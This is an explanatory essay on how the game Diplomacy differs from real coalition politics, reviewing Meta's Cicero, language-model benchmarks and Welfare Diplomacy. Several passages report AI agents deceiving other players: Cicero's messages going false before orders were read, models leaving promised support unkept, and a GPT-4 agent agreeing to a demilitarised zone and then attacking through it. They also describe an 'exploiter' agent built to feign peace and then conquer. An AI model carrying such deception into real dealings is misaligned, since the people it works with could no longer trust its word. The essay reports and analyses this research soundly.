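# How the Game of Diplomacy Differs from Real-World Coalition Politics

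## How does Diplomacy work, and why is it used to test AI?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in 1954 and was selling it by 1959. Each player controls one Great Power: Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The game has no dice, and the only luck is in the random assignment of powers to players.

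The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre sustains one army or fleet. Six powers start with three centres and Russia starts with four, which leaves twelve that nobody owns. Players who capture centres can build more units, and a player who holds 18 centres, a bare majority, wins.

Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and both begin with conversation. Players can talk privately in small groups, lie, threaten, spread rumours or sign written agreements, but nothing they say or sign binds them. Each player then secretly writes one order per unit, everyone reveals their orders at the same time, and fixed rules determine what happens. After the fall turn, players count their centres and add or remove units to match. Players call this version full-press Diplomacy. No-press Diplomacy is the same game without the conversation.

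### Why one power rarely advances alone

Every army and fleet has a strength of one. An attacker needs more strength than the defender, and a tie leaves every unit where it was, so a single unit can never push another out of a province without support. To give support, a unit that could itself have moved into the contested province gives up its move for the turn and adds its strength to another unit's attack or defence. The two units can belong to different players, and players spend much of their negotiation arranging this support. An attack on a supporting unit "cuts" the support, even if the attack fails, unless it comes from the province at which the support is aimed.

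The sample game in Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) includes a fight over Rumania, a supply centre on the Black Sea that Russia holds with a fleet. In spring 1902 Turkey orders its army in Bulgaria into Rumania with support from its fleet in the Black Sea, which gives the attack a strength of two. Russian armies in Ukraine and Sevastopol support the fleet in Rumania, which gives the defence a strength of three, so the attack fails.

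In the fall Turkey attacks Rumania again with the same two units, and this time it also attacks Sevastopol from Armenia, which cuts Sevastopol's support for Rumania. Russia uses its army in Ukraine for something else, but its army in Galicia now supports Rumania. Without help, Turkey would fail again, at two against two. But Austria's army in Vienna attacks Galicia, which cuts the Russian support, and its army in Serbia supports the Turkish attack. The count is now three against one, and the Russian fleet, which has nowhere to retreat, is removed from the board. Either Austrian order alone would have been enough (two against one, or three against two).

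Turkey has to write its orders before it can see Austria's, though. Suppose Austria had promised support but instead sent its army from Serbia into Bulgaria, backed by its fleet in Greece. Austria would have had enough force to take Bulgaria whether or not the Turkish army had left for Rumania. Because supply centres change ownership in fall turns, Turkey would have lost the centre, and it would have learned of the attack only when the players read out the orders. Players call an attack on a supposed ally a stab. Turkey needs the army in Serbia to make its advance possible, but that army can also attack Turkey, so a promise of support is both very valuable and hard to rely on.

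### Seven rivals, any two of whom can gain together

A game can end in a solo win, where one player reaches 18 centres and takes the whole prize, or in a draw, where the surviving players agree to stop and share it equally. The total prize is the same either way, so the game is constant-sum. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses the more familiar term "zero-sum", which is equivalent once an equal share of the prize is subtracted from each player's result.

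Diplomacy is zero-sum among all seven players, but not between any two of them. In chess, whatever helps one player hurts the other, so neither has a reason to believe what the other says. Austria and Turkey, by contrast, have a common interest. An even split of the result gives each player a seventh, so the two have about 29% between them, and they can raise that joint share at Russia's expense. They also have a conflict, because a solo win takes 18 of the board's 34 supply centres and only one of them can get it. Situations where the same parties can gain both by cooperating and by competing are called mixed-motive, and every pair of players in Diplomacy is in one as long as there is a third player left to take from.

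### Why AI researchers took it up

Diplomacy has interested AI researchers since at least 1988, when Kraus and Lehmann described an agent called Diplomat. For a long time, such programs used hand-written reasoning and bargained in a fixed code of proposals and acceptances. The game attracted later groups because it differs from chess, Go and poker, where computers had already won. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that communication has no value in those purely adversarial games.

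Much of the earlier success came from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, certain self-play algorithms converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee no longer holds once a player needs allies, because the program may develop habits that work well among its own copies but make no sense to a human partner. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this happen even in "no-press" games, which allow no conversation. A self-play program that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly in no-press games with several humans.

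The broader case for testing AI on Diplomacy is that its players have both shared and conflicting interests. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, quote a working group on cooperative AI as saying that real relationships "almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests". The group offered Diplomacy as an example of an environment with this mixture. That seems a fair reason to prefer Diplomacy to chess as a test of bargaining, but it doesn't show that the game's particular mixture resembles the one that states, firms or parties face.

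### Cicero

The best-known result came in 2022 from Cicero, a system built by Meta. Its two main parts were a language model that wrote the messages and a planning module that set their purpose.

The raw material was a record of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included conversation, nearly 13 million messages in all. Meta's team used these to train a model that predicted, from the board and the talk so far, what a human in each seat would probably do. Pure imitation is brittle, so the planner corrected it. It assumed that each player *i* picks a policy π (a set of probabilities over possible orders) that maximises

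U = u(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the value the player can expect, given what the others do. The second term penalises the policy for straying from τ, the imitation model's prediction of human behaviour. D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy strays, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The planner predicts that people will play as they usually do when λ is large, and that they will do whatever is best for them when it is small. Cicero used this same calculation to deal with lies, with no separate lie detector during play. A promise shifted τ towards the promised move, and the value term shifted the final prediction away from that move if keeping the promise would have hurt the speaker too much.

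The planner then selected orders for Cicero that did well against the predicted orders of everyone else. It also selected a move for the player Cicero was talking to, choosing the plausible move most useful to Cicero. The pair of planned moves formed an "intent", and the language model, fairly small at 2.7 billion parameters, wrote a message to fit it. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the partner's help, the model might write a message requesting support for that move. Filters then removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or gave away something damaging. Intents helped keep messages consistent with the plan. Experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages from 126 situations to be consistent with it, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board state but no intents.

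Cicero recomputed its plan each time it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version at the end of the turn. A message could therefore match the plan when Cicero sent it but be false by the time the orders were read. Cicero also considered conversation only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

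Between August and October 2022 the team entered Cicero in 40 games of an online "blitz" league, which has very short turns, against 82 different people who had not been told they were playing a program. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played five or more. The usual summary, "more than double the average", is accurate but slightly flattering, because a high score for one player in a constant-sum game leaves less for the other six (74.2% split six ways is 12.4%). Cicero scored about 1.8 times the even share of 14.3%, which is still a strong result for a program.

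### General language models at the board

Cicero needed millions of human messages and a purpose-built planner, but by 2025 a program could complete a game without either. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness, software that turns the board into text and a model's written replies into orders. For every unit, the text lists nearby enemies, nearby supply centres and legal moves. The model also gets a private diary and a list of friends and enemies. With this harness, ordinary language models can negotiate and play a full game without any training on it, and a 24-billion-parameter model can do so for about a dollar a game.

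Playing a whole game is easier than playing it well. In the benchmark, each tested model played 20 games, always as France, against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6, and the smallest models scored around 30. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders as invalid. No humans took part, so these scores can't be compared with Cicero's league score.

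The results also depended heavily on the instructions. The models tended to play passively by default, but when Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand aggression, Devstral-Small's record as France went from 3 wins in 10 to 9 in 10. So a Diplomacy score from a setup like this measures a model together with its prompt, and may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

Similarly, some of the broken promises that Duffy and colleagues counted were probably mistakes in writing orders rather than betrayals. The researchers had a language model pick out the promises that four of the tested models made, and then check them against the next set of orders. Promises of support, the kind that Turkey needed from Austria, went unkept between 66% and 76% of the time. But the check counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the researchers also found that untrained models seldom issue support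 orders and often get them wrong when they do.

### What the rulebook fixes and what a test adds

Some features of all these experiments come from Diplomacy itself. The possible orders never change, all players move at once, and no authority enforces deals. A player also cannot withdraw and take anything with them. If someone leaves, their units stay on the map, motionless and open to attack, until a replacement takes over or another player destroys them.

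Other features come from whoever runs the test. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a game ends only when a player holds 18 centres or the players agree to a draw, so it has no fixed last year. The 2023 edition also lets players agree in advance to stop after a set number of turns or hours, in which case whoever has the most centres wins. Neither edition hides who is playing, and both allow far more time to talk than Cicero's league did.

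| | Wizards of the Coast, 2008 | Renegade Game Studios, 2023 | Cicero's league, 2022 | Duffy and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | None | Only if set in advance | 1908 | 1925 |
| Talks | 30 minutes, then 15 a turn | 30 minutes, then 15 a turn | 5 minutes a turn | 3 rounds of messages |
| Other players | People at a table | People at a table | People with hidden usernames | Six copies of one model |
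| Result without a solo win | Equal shares | Equal shares, or most centres wins | Shares by squared centre count | Years survived plus centres |

Each of these additions can change what a sensible player does. When allies know which year is the last, they know when a stab can no longer be punished. Hidden names stop a player's reputation from carrying over to the next game, and five minutes leaves little time for a complicated deal.

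Brown and colleagues note that solo wins are much less common than games that stop short of one, so it matters how those games are scored. Suppose four players survive with 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres. In an agreed draw, each gets 25%. In Cicero's league, which squared each player's centres and divided by the sum of the squares, they would get about 45%, 31%, 15% and 8%. Under the 2023 turn limit, the player with 12 wins outright. The player with 5 centres would therefore welcome a draw, while the player with 12 has good reason to refuse it and wait for the turn limit.

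The 2025 benchmark departs further from the board game. Its score adds the number of years a player survives to the number of centres held, with a bonus for winning early. If all seven seats were scored that way, every player still alive in 1925 would get the same 25 points for survival, and the players' combined score would no longer be constant.

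## Which parts of real coalition-building does the game capture?

Calhamer got the idea for the game from a magazine article he read in 1945 about European diplomacy between 1815 and 1914. As he recalled in *The Invention of Diplomacy*, the article argued that the world was safest with several great powers of roughly equal strength, because the others could unite against any aggressor and make it back down. He left open whether this would work in practice, but he thought it could make a good game.

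Calhamer took Diplomacy's incentives from the card game Hearts. He and his friends noticed that Hearts was at its best when everyone cooperated against the leader, and he realised that negotiation would let players persuade each other to do this. At Harvard he then studied under the historian Sidney Fay, whose book on the origins of the First World War described secret arrangements between two or three governments. Calhamer found them almost as brief and pointed as the deals players make during a game.

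Calhamer let players lie because this was realistic and also much easier to run than a game with enforced agreements. Some players wanted a class of binding alliances, but he rejected the idea as unrealistic in *A Dozen Years of "Diplomacy"* (1966). He had heard of a Californian group that tried them and spent the whole game arguing over who had broken which agreement.

So the game resembles the diplomacy of that century partly because Calhamer designed it to. He chose 1914 as the setting because several powers were then more or less equal, and he later adjusted the map to make them more equal. Players ganging up on a leader therefore isn't independent evidence that states do the same. Behavior that players come up with unprompted by the rules is more informative.

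### Keeping a promise without a court

The rules don't mention demilitarised zones, but players create them. *Introduction to Diplomacy* (Calhamer, 1975) gives the example of Germany and Russia agreeing to stay out of Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea, which lie between the two powers and contain no supply centres. The pact tends to last because breaking it gains so little. If Russia moves an army into Silesia, it captures nothing that turn, and Germany has time to respond. Austria's army in Serbia, by contrast, could have taken a Turkish centre at once.

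Players can also reassure each other through what they build. Turkey may offer Russia an alliance and promise to build only fleets, which can't enter Russia's inland provinces. Russia can check that promise every time Turkey adds a unit. Italy can also see the new fleets and has reason to worry about where they will go.

*Where's the Diplomacy in Diplomacy?* (Arnold, 2014) describes similar inventions among students. Arnold, a political scientist, has teams play for the first two weeks of his introductory course on international relations, before he teaches the theory. Students have proposed demilitarised zones and ways to monitor alliances, and some neighbouring teams have settled into leaving each other alone without negotiating it. A team that breaks its promises risks a reputation as a bad ally.

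This is Arnold's own account of his teaching. He gives no counts of how often any of this happened, and he has no control group because he has never taught the course without the game. The students may also have heard of demilitarised zones from the news. Still, his account suggests that beginners playing the game face a real problem of diplomacy and try some of the real remedies.

Arnold also uses the game to explain why the Concert of Europe, the great powers' system of conferences after 1815, failed to keep the peace. Its meetings were ad hoc, so governments couldn't be sure there would be another, and the prospect of future dealings did little to restrain them. Diplomacy players know that another turn is coming, at least until the game nears its end, so in this respect the game may encourage cooperation more than the system that inspired it did.

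### Guarding one border while fighting on another

A player with seven units and three neighbours can't use all seven against one neighbour. Calhamer observes that many players hold back a unit or two in case an ally attacks, which slows their advance elsewhere. An ally they could fully trust would free those units, so trust has direct military value. Italy and Austria have adjacent centres at Venice and Trieste, and sometimes both take the risk of moving their units out of them on the first turn. Each then has one more unit to use elsewhere, but if only one of them moves out, that player will probably lose the game.

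A power's strength depends heavily on how many neighbours it has. Once the unowned centres are gone, Turkey typically borders two other powers and Germany borders five. Among players who make few lasting agreements, Calhamer ranks Turkey as the strongest power and Germany as the weakest. Arnold's students learn from this why Germany feared a war on two fronts. However, Calhamer warns players that Germany is weaker in the game than it was in reality, and Turkey is stronger.

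### Who should join whom?

Balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to combine against any state that threatens to dominate the rest, because those that help it now may be its next victims.

The political scientist William Riker made a different prediction in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He argued that in a zero-sum contest where the winning coalition can divide the prize among its members however it likes, rational, well-informed players will form a coalition just big enough to win, because any extra member takes a share without being needed. A winning coalition is "minimal" if losing any one member would stop it from winning.

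Suppose five players are left in a game of Diplomacy, with A holding 12 centres, B 8, C 6, D 5 and E 3. If a coalition could win by jointly holding 18 centres, there would be four minimal winning coalitions. The shares below assume that partners divide the prize in proportion to the centres they bring.

| Coalition | Centres | Shares of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 18 | A 67%, C 33% |
| B, C and D | 19 | B 42%, C 32%, D 26% |
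| A and B | 20 | A 60%, B 40% |
| A, D and E | 20 | A 60%, D 25%, E 15% |

Riker's reasoning favours a coalition of A and C, because it is the smallest and gives each of them more than any other would. Under balance-of-power theory, B, C, D and perhaps E would instead combine against A, the leader. The theories disagree most sharply about whether C should join or resist A.

In Diplomacy, C should usually resist. If A and C join forces, they hold 18 centres between them, but neither has won. They can share only a draw, and they must eliminate B, D and E to keep it to themselves. Calhamer thinks that two allies with 18 units have good chances, since the other players have only 16, and that the allies can agree to stop at 17 centres each. But A would have to take just 5 of the remaining 16 centres and leave 11 for C, despite starting with twice C's strength. If they split their conquests evenly,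 A reaches 18 and wins alone when C has only 12.

A two-way draw gives C 50% of the prize, while a draw among all five gives it 20%. If C were certain of the five-way draw, it should join A only if it thought there was at least a 40% chance that A would stop and share. The offer would be more attractive from an ally of C's size, who would be no closer than C to winning alone.

The players resisting A also need fewer centres than Riker's count implies. They only need to keep A from reaching 18, which they can do by holding 17 between them. B, C and E have exactly 17, so if they can defend them all, they can save the draw even if A conquers all of D. Calhamer's *Objectives Other Than Winning* describes a postal game in which the last three players held 17, 11 and 6 centres. The weakest couldn't attack the second-placed player without letting the leader win, so the two joined forces, held out,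 and got a three-way draw.

But the leader also shared in that draw. Players who stop a leader can't keep the prize for themselves or divide it as they choose. They can only increase their equal shares by eliminating someone. With five survivors each gets 20%, and with four each gets 25%, so B, C and D have a reason to destroy E even while they need help against A. Calhamer says that middle-sized powers often do both, and that the leader may warn the smallest players about this to split the opposition. Players still have Riker's incentive to shed unnecessary partners, but the aim is to reduce the number of survivors rather than the size of a winning majority.

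It's also unclear when the other players should stop pursuing their own gains. Calhamer compares the leader's units with the number of centres the leader still needs. A leader with 12 units needs 6 more centres and can send two units against each on average, while a leader with 14 units needs 4 more and can send three and a half. Calhamer suggests a last-ditch defence at around 14 units. At 12, each of the other players may still hope that someone else will stop the leader, and he says that players almost always form the grand alliance too late.

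Balancing also depends on what players think the goal is. Some value finishing second, though the rulebook gives no credit for it. If B is one of them, it may attack C and let A win. Scoring players by their centre counts, as Cicero's test league did, gives B a similar incentive.

### What players can learn from each other's words

A player choosing allies relies mainly on what the others have done and what they say. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) examines both in 249 online games with 145,000 messages. Turns in these games lasted nine days on average, so players had far more time to talk than in a blitz game.

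The researchers used the orders to identify friends and enemies. A stable friendship required at least two consecutive acts of support, in both directions, over at least three turns. If it ended with two or more hostile acts, they counted it as a betrayal. They then matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, from a similar stage of a game, that never ended in betrayal.

Past cooperation was a useful but imperfect guide to whether a friendship would last. Friendships that had lasted two turns ended 35% of the time, compared with 23% for those that had lasted ten or more. Friends were also about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends.

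Players' messages gave weaker signs of a coming betrayal. Future betrayers tended to be more positive and polite than their victims, and referred less to future plans. Shortly before the attack, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more so. A statistical model that used such cues could distinguish betrayals from lasting friendships with 57% accuracy, against 52% for chance. Niculae and colleagues say that this beats the victims, who did no better than chance, but that comparison follows from how they selected the cases. A player who saw an attack coming would have stopped helping or struck first, and so wouldn't be counted as an unsuspecting victim. The model also ignored positions on the map, which are probably the first thing an experienced player would check.

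Orders can show that a player broke a promise but not whether they meant to keep it, so researchers have to ask the players to count lies. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had players label whether each message they sent was truthful and whether they believed each message they received. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues used the same method for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) in 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats.

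The humans sent each other 2,276 messages and labelled 45 of them, about 2%, as lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages, about 7%, but only five of those were among the 45. They would have caught about three by picking 162 messages at random. The exact detection rate is uncertain with so few lies, but there is little sign that people could detect them. The setting was also unusual, because turns lasted ten minutes and players knew that bots were present.

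A 2% rate of lying can understate how much of the negotiation was harmful. A stab, or betrayal, may need only one false message, which is believable because of the many true ones before it. Wongkamjan and colleagues also note that some top players deceive others without ever saying anything untrue.

### States, firms and factions

The game most closely resembles coalitions between states, as Calhamer intended. No higher authority can reliably force an ally to fight, so governments, like players, rely on past conduct, visible preparations and agreements that would be damaging to break. Rosen, in *Diplomacy and International Relations Theory*, suggests the game as a model of neorealism, a theory that treats states as similar units in a world without a common government. But real states have ways to balance against a leader, and motives for helping an ally, that the game lacks. *Balance of Power*,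 an essay by a Diplomacy hobbyist, points out that England can't subsidise its allies in the game as it did in history. Arnold adds that the game doesn't represent the ethnic and religious ties between Russia and Serbia.

The game captures firms' dependence on others and their divided attention well. A company may buy components from a rival in one market while fighting it in another. Firms can usually write contracts and sue, unlike players, who can't enforce promises. Members of an illegal cartel are an exception, because they can't ask a court to punish a cheat and have to watch each other's prices instead. Firms also have less reason than players to unite against a leader, since no particular market share ends the contest and a large rival may be a profitable partner.

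Political factions fall somewhere in between. Courts rarely enforce a promise to vote for someone else's bill or candidate, and a public vote reveals who kept their word, much as the reading of orders does in Diplomacy. After a secret leadership ballot, factions know less about who kept their word than Diplomacy players do. Riker's theory fits factions much better than it fits the game, because several factions with a joint majority can take power together and divide the offices among themselves. The largest faction is therefore often a desirable partner rather than a common enemy, and C would have good reason to accept A's offer.

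## What changes when a settlement can leave everyone better off?

Governments can often increase the total they have to share by reaching an agreement. Two countries that open their border to trade may both become richer, and two that build a dam together may both get electricity that neither could have produced alone. Countries that avoid a war save the lives and money they would have lost fighting it.

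Diplomacy has no settlement that leaves every player better off. Even in the opening, when the players can divide the twelve unowned centres without a fight, those centres don't enlarge the prize. Once they are taken, a player can gain a centre only if someone else loses one.

When Meta announced Cicero, the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected in The Conversation that real diplomacy isn't zero-sum, because two countries can agree not to go to war "and both will win". How much this matters depends on what countries gain by not fighting and whether Diplomacy players can gain it too.

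### What two sides save by settling

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments ever fight, given that war is costly and they could agree on a settlement beforehand. In his model, states A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. The war costs them c_A and c_B.

Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 1, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 0.1. On average, A gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it should prefer any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it should prefer any settlement that gives A less than 0.7. Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore leaves both sides better off than war. In general, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance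 of winning and c_A and c_B are each side's cost of war.

The range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined cost of war. If war cost each side only 0.01, the range would run from 0.59 to 0.61. If war cost nothing, the range would shrink to a single point, 0.6, and neither side would gain by settling there instead of fighting.

Even with a wide range of acceptable settlements, the two sides disagree about which one to choose. A wants 0.7 and B wants A to have only 0.5, and any movement between those figures helps one side and hurts the other. States can also fail to reach any settlement in the range, because they have reasons to misrepresent their strength or can't trust each other to keep a deal.

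These figures assume that both sides care only about their average result. Fearon points out that if they dislike gambling, there is a range of settlements both prefer to war even if war costs nothing. For example, if each side values a share at its square root, A would accept any share above 0.36 rather than fight such a war, and B would let A have any share up to 0.84.

In Diplomacy too, a settlement may leave every player better off, even though the scores always add up to the same total. Someone who prefers a guaranteed seventh of the prize to a one-in-seven chance of the whole would welcome a seven-way draw. A program that simply maximises its average score has no such reason to accept one.

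### The other five players collect the cost

Two players who fight each other in Diplomacy also lose by it, because their units are busy on one border and their other neighbours can take supply centres behind them. In Fearon's model, what the two sides lose by fighting is lost to everyone, whereas in Diplomacy it goes to the other players. The table compares his example with an invented war between Austria and Turkey. All figures are percentages of the prize.

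| | First party | Second party | Other players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon's states settle at 0.6 | 60 | 40 | none | 100 |
| Fearon's states fight | 50 | 30 | none | 80 |
| Austria and Turkey keep the peace | 16 | 14 | 70 | 100 |
| Austria and Turkey fight | 12 | 10 | 78 | 100 |

Austria and Turkey have a bargaining range, like the states in Fearon's model. They expect a combined 30% in peace, but in war Austria expects only 12% and Turkey 10%, so both gain from any division of the 30% that gives Austria between 12% and 20%. But peace between them reduces the other five players' combined share by 8 percentage points, and no settlement can make all seven better off.

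This affects how bystanders behave. In Diplomacy, England has a reason to start a quarrel between Austria and Turkey, and little reason to settle one unless it wants them to fight someone else, such as a player who is close to winning. Outsiders can profit from real wars too, for instance by selling weapons. But they may also lose trade, receive refugees or get drawn into the fighting, so they can have reasons to mediate that a Diplomacy player lacks.

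An alliance in Diplomacy also has to take its gains from another player. A trade agreement can benefit two countries without necessarily hurting a third.

### Paying for a deal

Negotiators commonly make a settlement easier through side payments, in which one party gives the other something from outside the dispute, such as money. They also link issues, settling several disputes together so that each party gives way where it cares less.

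Fearon's examples of side payments include the United States' purchase of Louisiana from France, which both governments preferred to having no deal. Threats of force in the US Senate apparently also made Napoleon keener to sell. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the war came anyway.

Political parties more often compensate each other with policies and ministries. When the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed a British government in 2010, the Liberal Democrats accepted spending cuts earlier than they had wanted. The Conservatives accepted a referendum on the voting system and then campaigned against changing it.

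Linking issues can add value. Suppose one party would gain 8 points from getting its way on the budget and 2 from getting its way on voting reform, and for the other party these numbers are reversed. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points, but if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each gets 8.

Diplomacy players make similar trades. Austria may leave Rumania to Russia if Russia stays out of Serbia. But anything they can offer each other, whether a centre, support or safe passage, is valuable only because it improves someone's chances in the game. If the trade improves the prospects of both Austria and Russia, it worsens those of the other players by the same total amount.

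A supply centre is also indivisible, because only one player can own it. Some real disputes seem indivisible too. The Franco-Prussian War began with a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that anyone thought of having the two candidates take turns. He still thinks that governments could in principle get around most such problems with payments, turns or lotteries. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid a war.

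In his model, a lottery that gave A the whole prize 60% of the time would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. Powell (2006) likewise argues that indivisibility doesn't eliminate the bargaining range, and he puts more weight on whether the parties can commit to a deal.

### How far does Walsh's objection go?

Walsh is right about the seven players as a group, and this limits what we can learn from Cicero's score. Even if Cicero had persuaded everyone to accept a settlement they preferred to fighting on, the average score of the seven players would still have been 14.3%. Its own 25.8% shows that it was good at winning a larger share, but not whether it could find a deal that benefited everyone.

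Walsh's example of two countries agreeing not to fight is less persuasive, because Austria and Turkey can make the same agreement in the game and both gain. Some skills may also carry over from the game, because even in Fearon's model the two sides must haggle over a fixed amount once they have agreed not to fight. Some real contests also have a nearly fixed prize. An election fills a set number of seats, and only one candidate can become party leader.

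The objection is most serious for negotiations such as peace talks, trade deals and climate agreements. A negotiator who has only learned to win a bigger share may not look for terms that would help everyone. Researchers can keep Diplomacy's board and change its payoffs to test whether AI systems behave differently when such terms exist.

### A version that rewards disarmament

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) keeps the map, orders and private conversations of the original game but changes the goal. Each winter, players earn welfare points equal to the number of centres they own minus the number of units they have. The game ends after a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

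A player with five centres and five units earns nothing. If it disbands three units, it earns three points that winter and three more every winter after that if it keeps its centres. Together, the seven players earn nothing in a year when they are fully armed, and 34 points in a year when they own every centre and have no units. Peace can therefore make everyone better off, which is impossible in the standard game.

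But undefended centres are easy to take. If a player's neighbours have all disarmed, the player can build two armies, giving up two points that winter, use them to capture two centres the next year, and then disband them. The new centres add two points a year, so the player recovers the lost points by the next winter and gains two more each year after that.

Mukobi and colleagues used a simplified board to show that rational players can still keep the peace. Six or more players each start with a home centre and one unit, and each takes one unowned centre on the first turn. A player with two centres and one unit earns one point a year, which rises to two if it disbands the unit.

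In a ten-year game, each player therefore gets 20 points if they all disarm in the first winter, but only 11 if they wait until the last. Both plans are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Waiting until the last winter is easy to sustain because everyone stays armed. Disarming early is better for all of them, but only works if the others would rearm and punish a raider together. (The proof has one exception near the end of the game, when too little time is left to retaliate.)

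In a second version of the simplified board, two players both want the same unowned centre, and either could get it in a peaceful equilibrium. Much as in the choice between 0.5 and 0.7 in Fearon's model, both players prefer peace to fighting but disagree about how to divide its benefits.

### How the models played

The researchers tested six language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model played all seven powers for ten game years, with three rounds of messages a turn. Each model played five games.

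The main score was root Nash welfare, which is the seventh root of the product of the seven players' average points per year. A group can't score well by sacrificing one member, because a single player with no points reduces the score to zero. The highest possible score is about 4.8 points a year, reached when six players hold five centres each, one holds four, and all seven disarm in the first winter.

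GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat players who chose their orders at random, and both fell short of the best possible result. Most of these models therefore showed little ability to cooperate in the game.

GPT-4's agents occupied unowned centres, soon began disbanding their units, and never rebuilt them. They hardly bargained. In one game, Austria said it would move towards Serbia and Bulgaria, Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria gave way at once. The concession kept the peace but gave little evidence of how the agents would handle a serious disagreement over shares.

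Under the standard rules, GPT-4 agents captured centres from each other far more often. In one of those games, Russia asked Austria to make Galicia a demilitarised zone. Austria agreed to move its army out, but it ordered that army into Russian territory and another army into Galicia.

This comparison supports Walsh, since the same model became much less aggressive when peace could benefit everyone. But the prompts also explained the new rules and goal, so the agents may have been responding partly to words such as "welfare". Even under the standard rules, the agents fought much less than human players usually do.

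### Peaceful agents were easy to rob

To test whether this peace could hold if one player cheated, Mukobi and colleagues built an "exploiter". It began by playing like the other GPT-4 agents. After three years, or sooner if the other players were down to ten units in total, it switched to a program trained to conquer territory in no-press Diplomacy. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4 to disband its units and collect points.

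A single exploiter profited at the expense of the other players when they were peaceful. With two exploiters, the measured gain was smaller, because they had to share the conquests and the researchers counted only the less successful one's gain. When exploiters played all seven powers, however, their welfare was lower than that of seven ordinary GPT-4 agents.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers tried a lone exploiter in five different seats, playing one game in each, and reported the most profitable game. That result shows that the peace was vulnerable, but it probably overstates what an exploiter would gain on average.

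The agents' messages help explain why they were such easy targets. In one game Germany took a home centre from England and built three new units. France, which had a single unit left, told Germany it was glad that their "peaceful coexistence" continued. In another game Russia captured every Turkish centre, which left Turkey unable to earn more points, but Turkey concluded that it had maximised its points by disbanding its army.

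These agents met only some of the equilibrium's requirements. They disarmed early but didn't punish raiders or organise a joint defence. A high welfare score in games among copies of one model can therefore come from good bargaining or from a habit of trusting everyone, and distinguishing the two requires adding a hostile player.

Human players who read the new rules before anyone had tried them instead expected everyone to expand first and disarm later, with stabs still likely near the end. They thought all seven players were extremely unlikely to make an early agreement and keep it. Some also expected that a player behind a strong defensive line could disband its spare units and collect points without worrying about the rest of the board.

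Welfare Diplomacy also captures only some of the gains that real agreements can bring. Players benefit from peace by spending less on their armies, but they gain nothing from their neighbours' prosperity. They can't trade goods, and a captured centre earns its new owner as much as it earned the old one. In reality, a conqueror may destroy much of what it wanted and lose a trading partner. Mukobi and colleagues considered letting players trade welfare points directly, which would have allowed side payments, but left this out.

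### Would newer models do the same?

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has since included the game as one of six in a general test of language models, where it contributes to the scores for planning, social reasoning and teamwork.

*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) used Welfare Diplomacy to study negotiation that depends on translation. Seven copies of a Gemma model played four-year games. They achieved higher welfare when they could talk than when they played in silence or exchanged random messages, so the content of their conversations mattered. Mukobi and colleagues had earlier found that welfare tended to rise with more rounds of messages.

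Mohammed and colleagues then ran 75 games in which the players were split into two language groups that communicated through a translation model. The models mistranslated "disarmament" as "armament" 46 times. Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflict (a correlation of 0.34), but the errors were almost unrelated to average welfare (−0.04). The errors may not have caused the conflict, since the games also differed in their languages and translation models.

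None of these games included an exploiter, so they don't show whether newer models defend themselves better than GPT-4 did. Simpler games suggest that newer models may be less trusting. In experiments for the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas, where each player gains by being selfish but all do worse than if everyone had cooperated.

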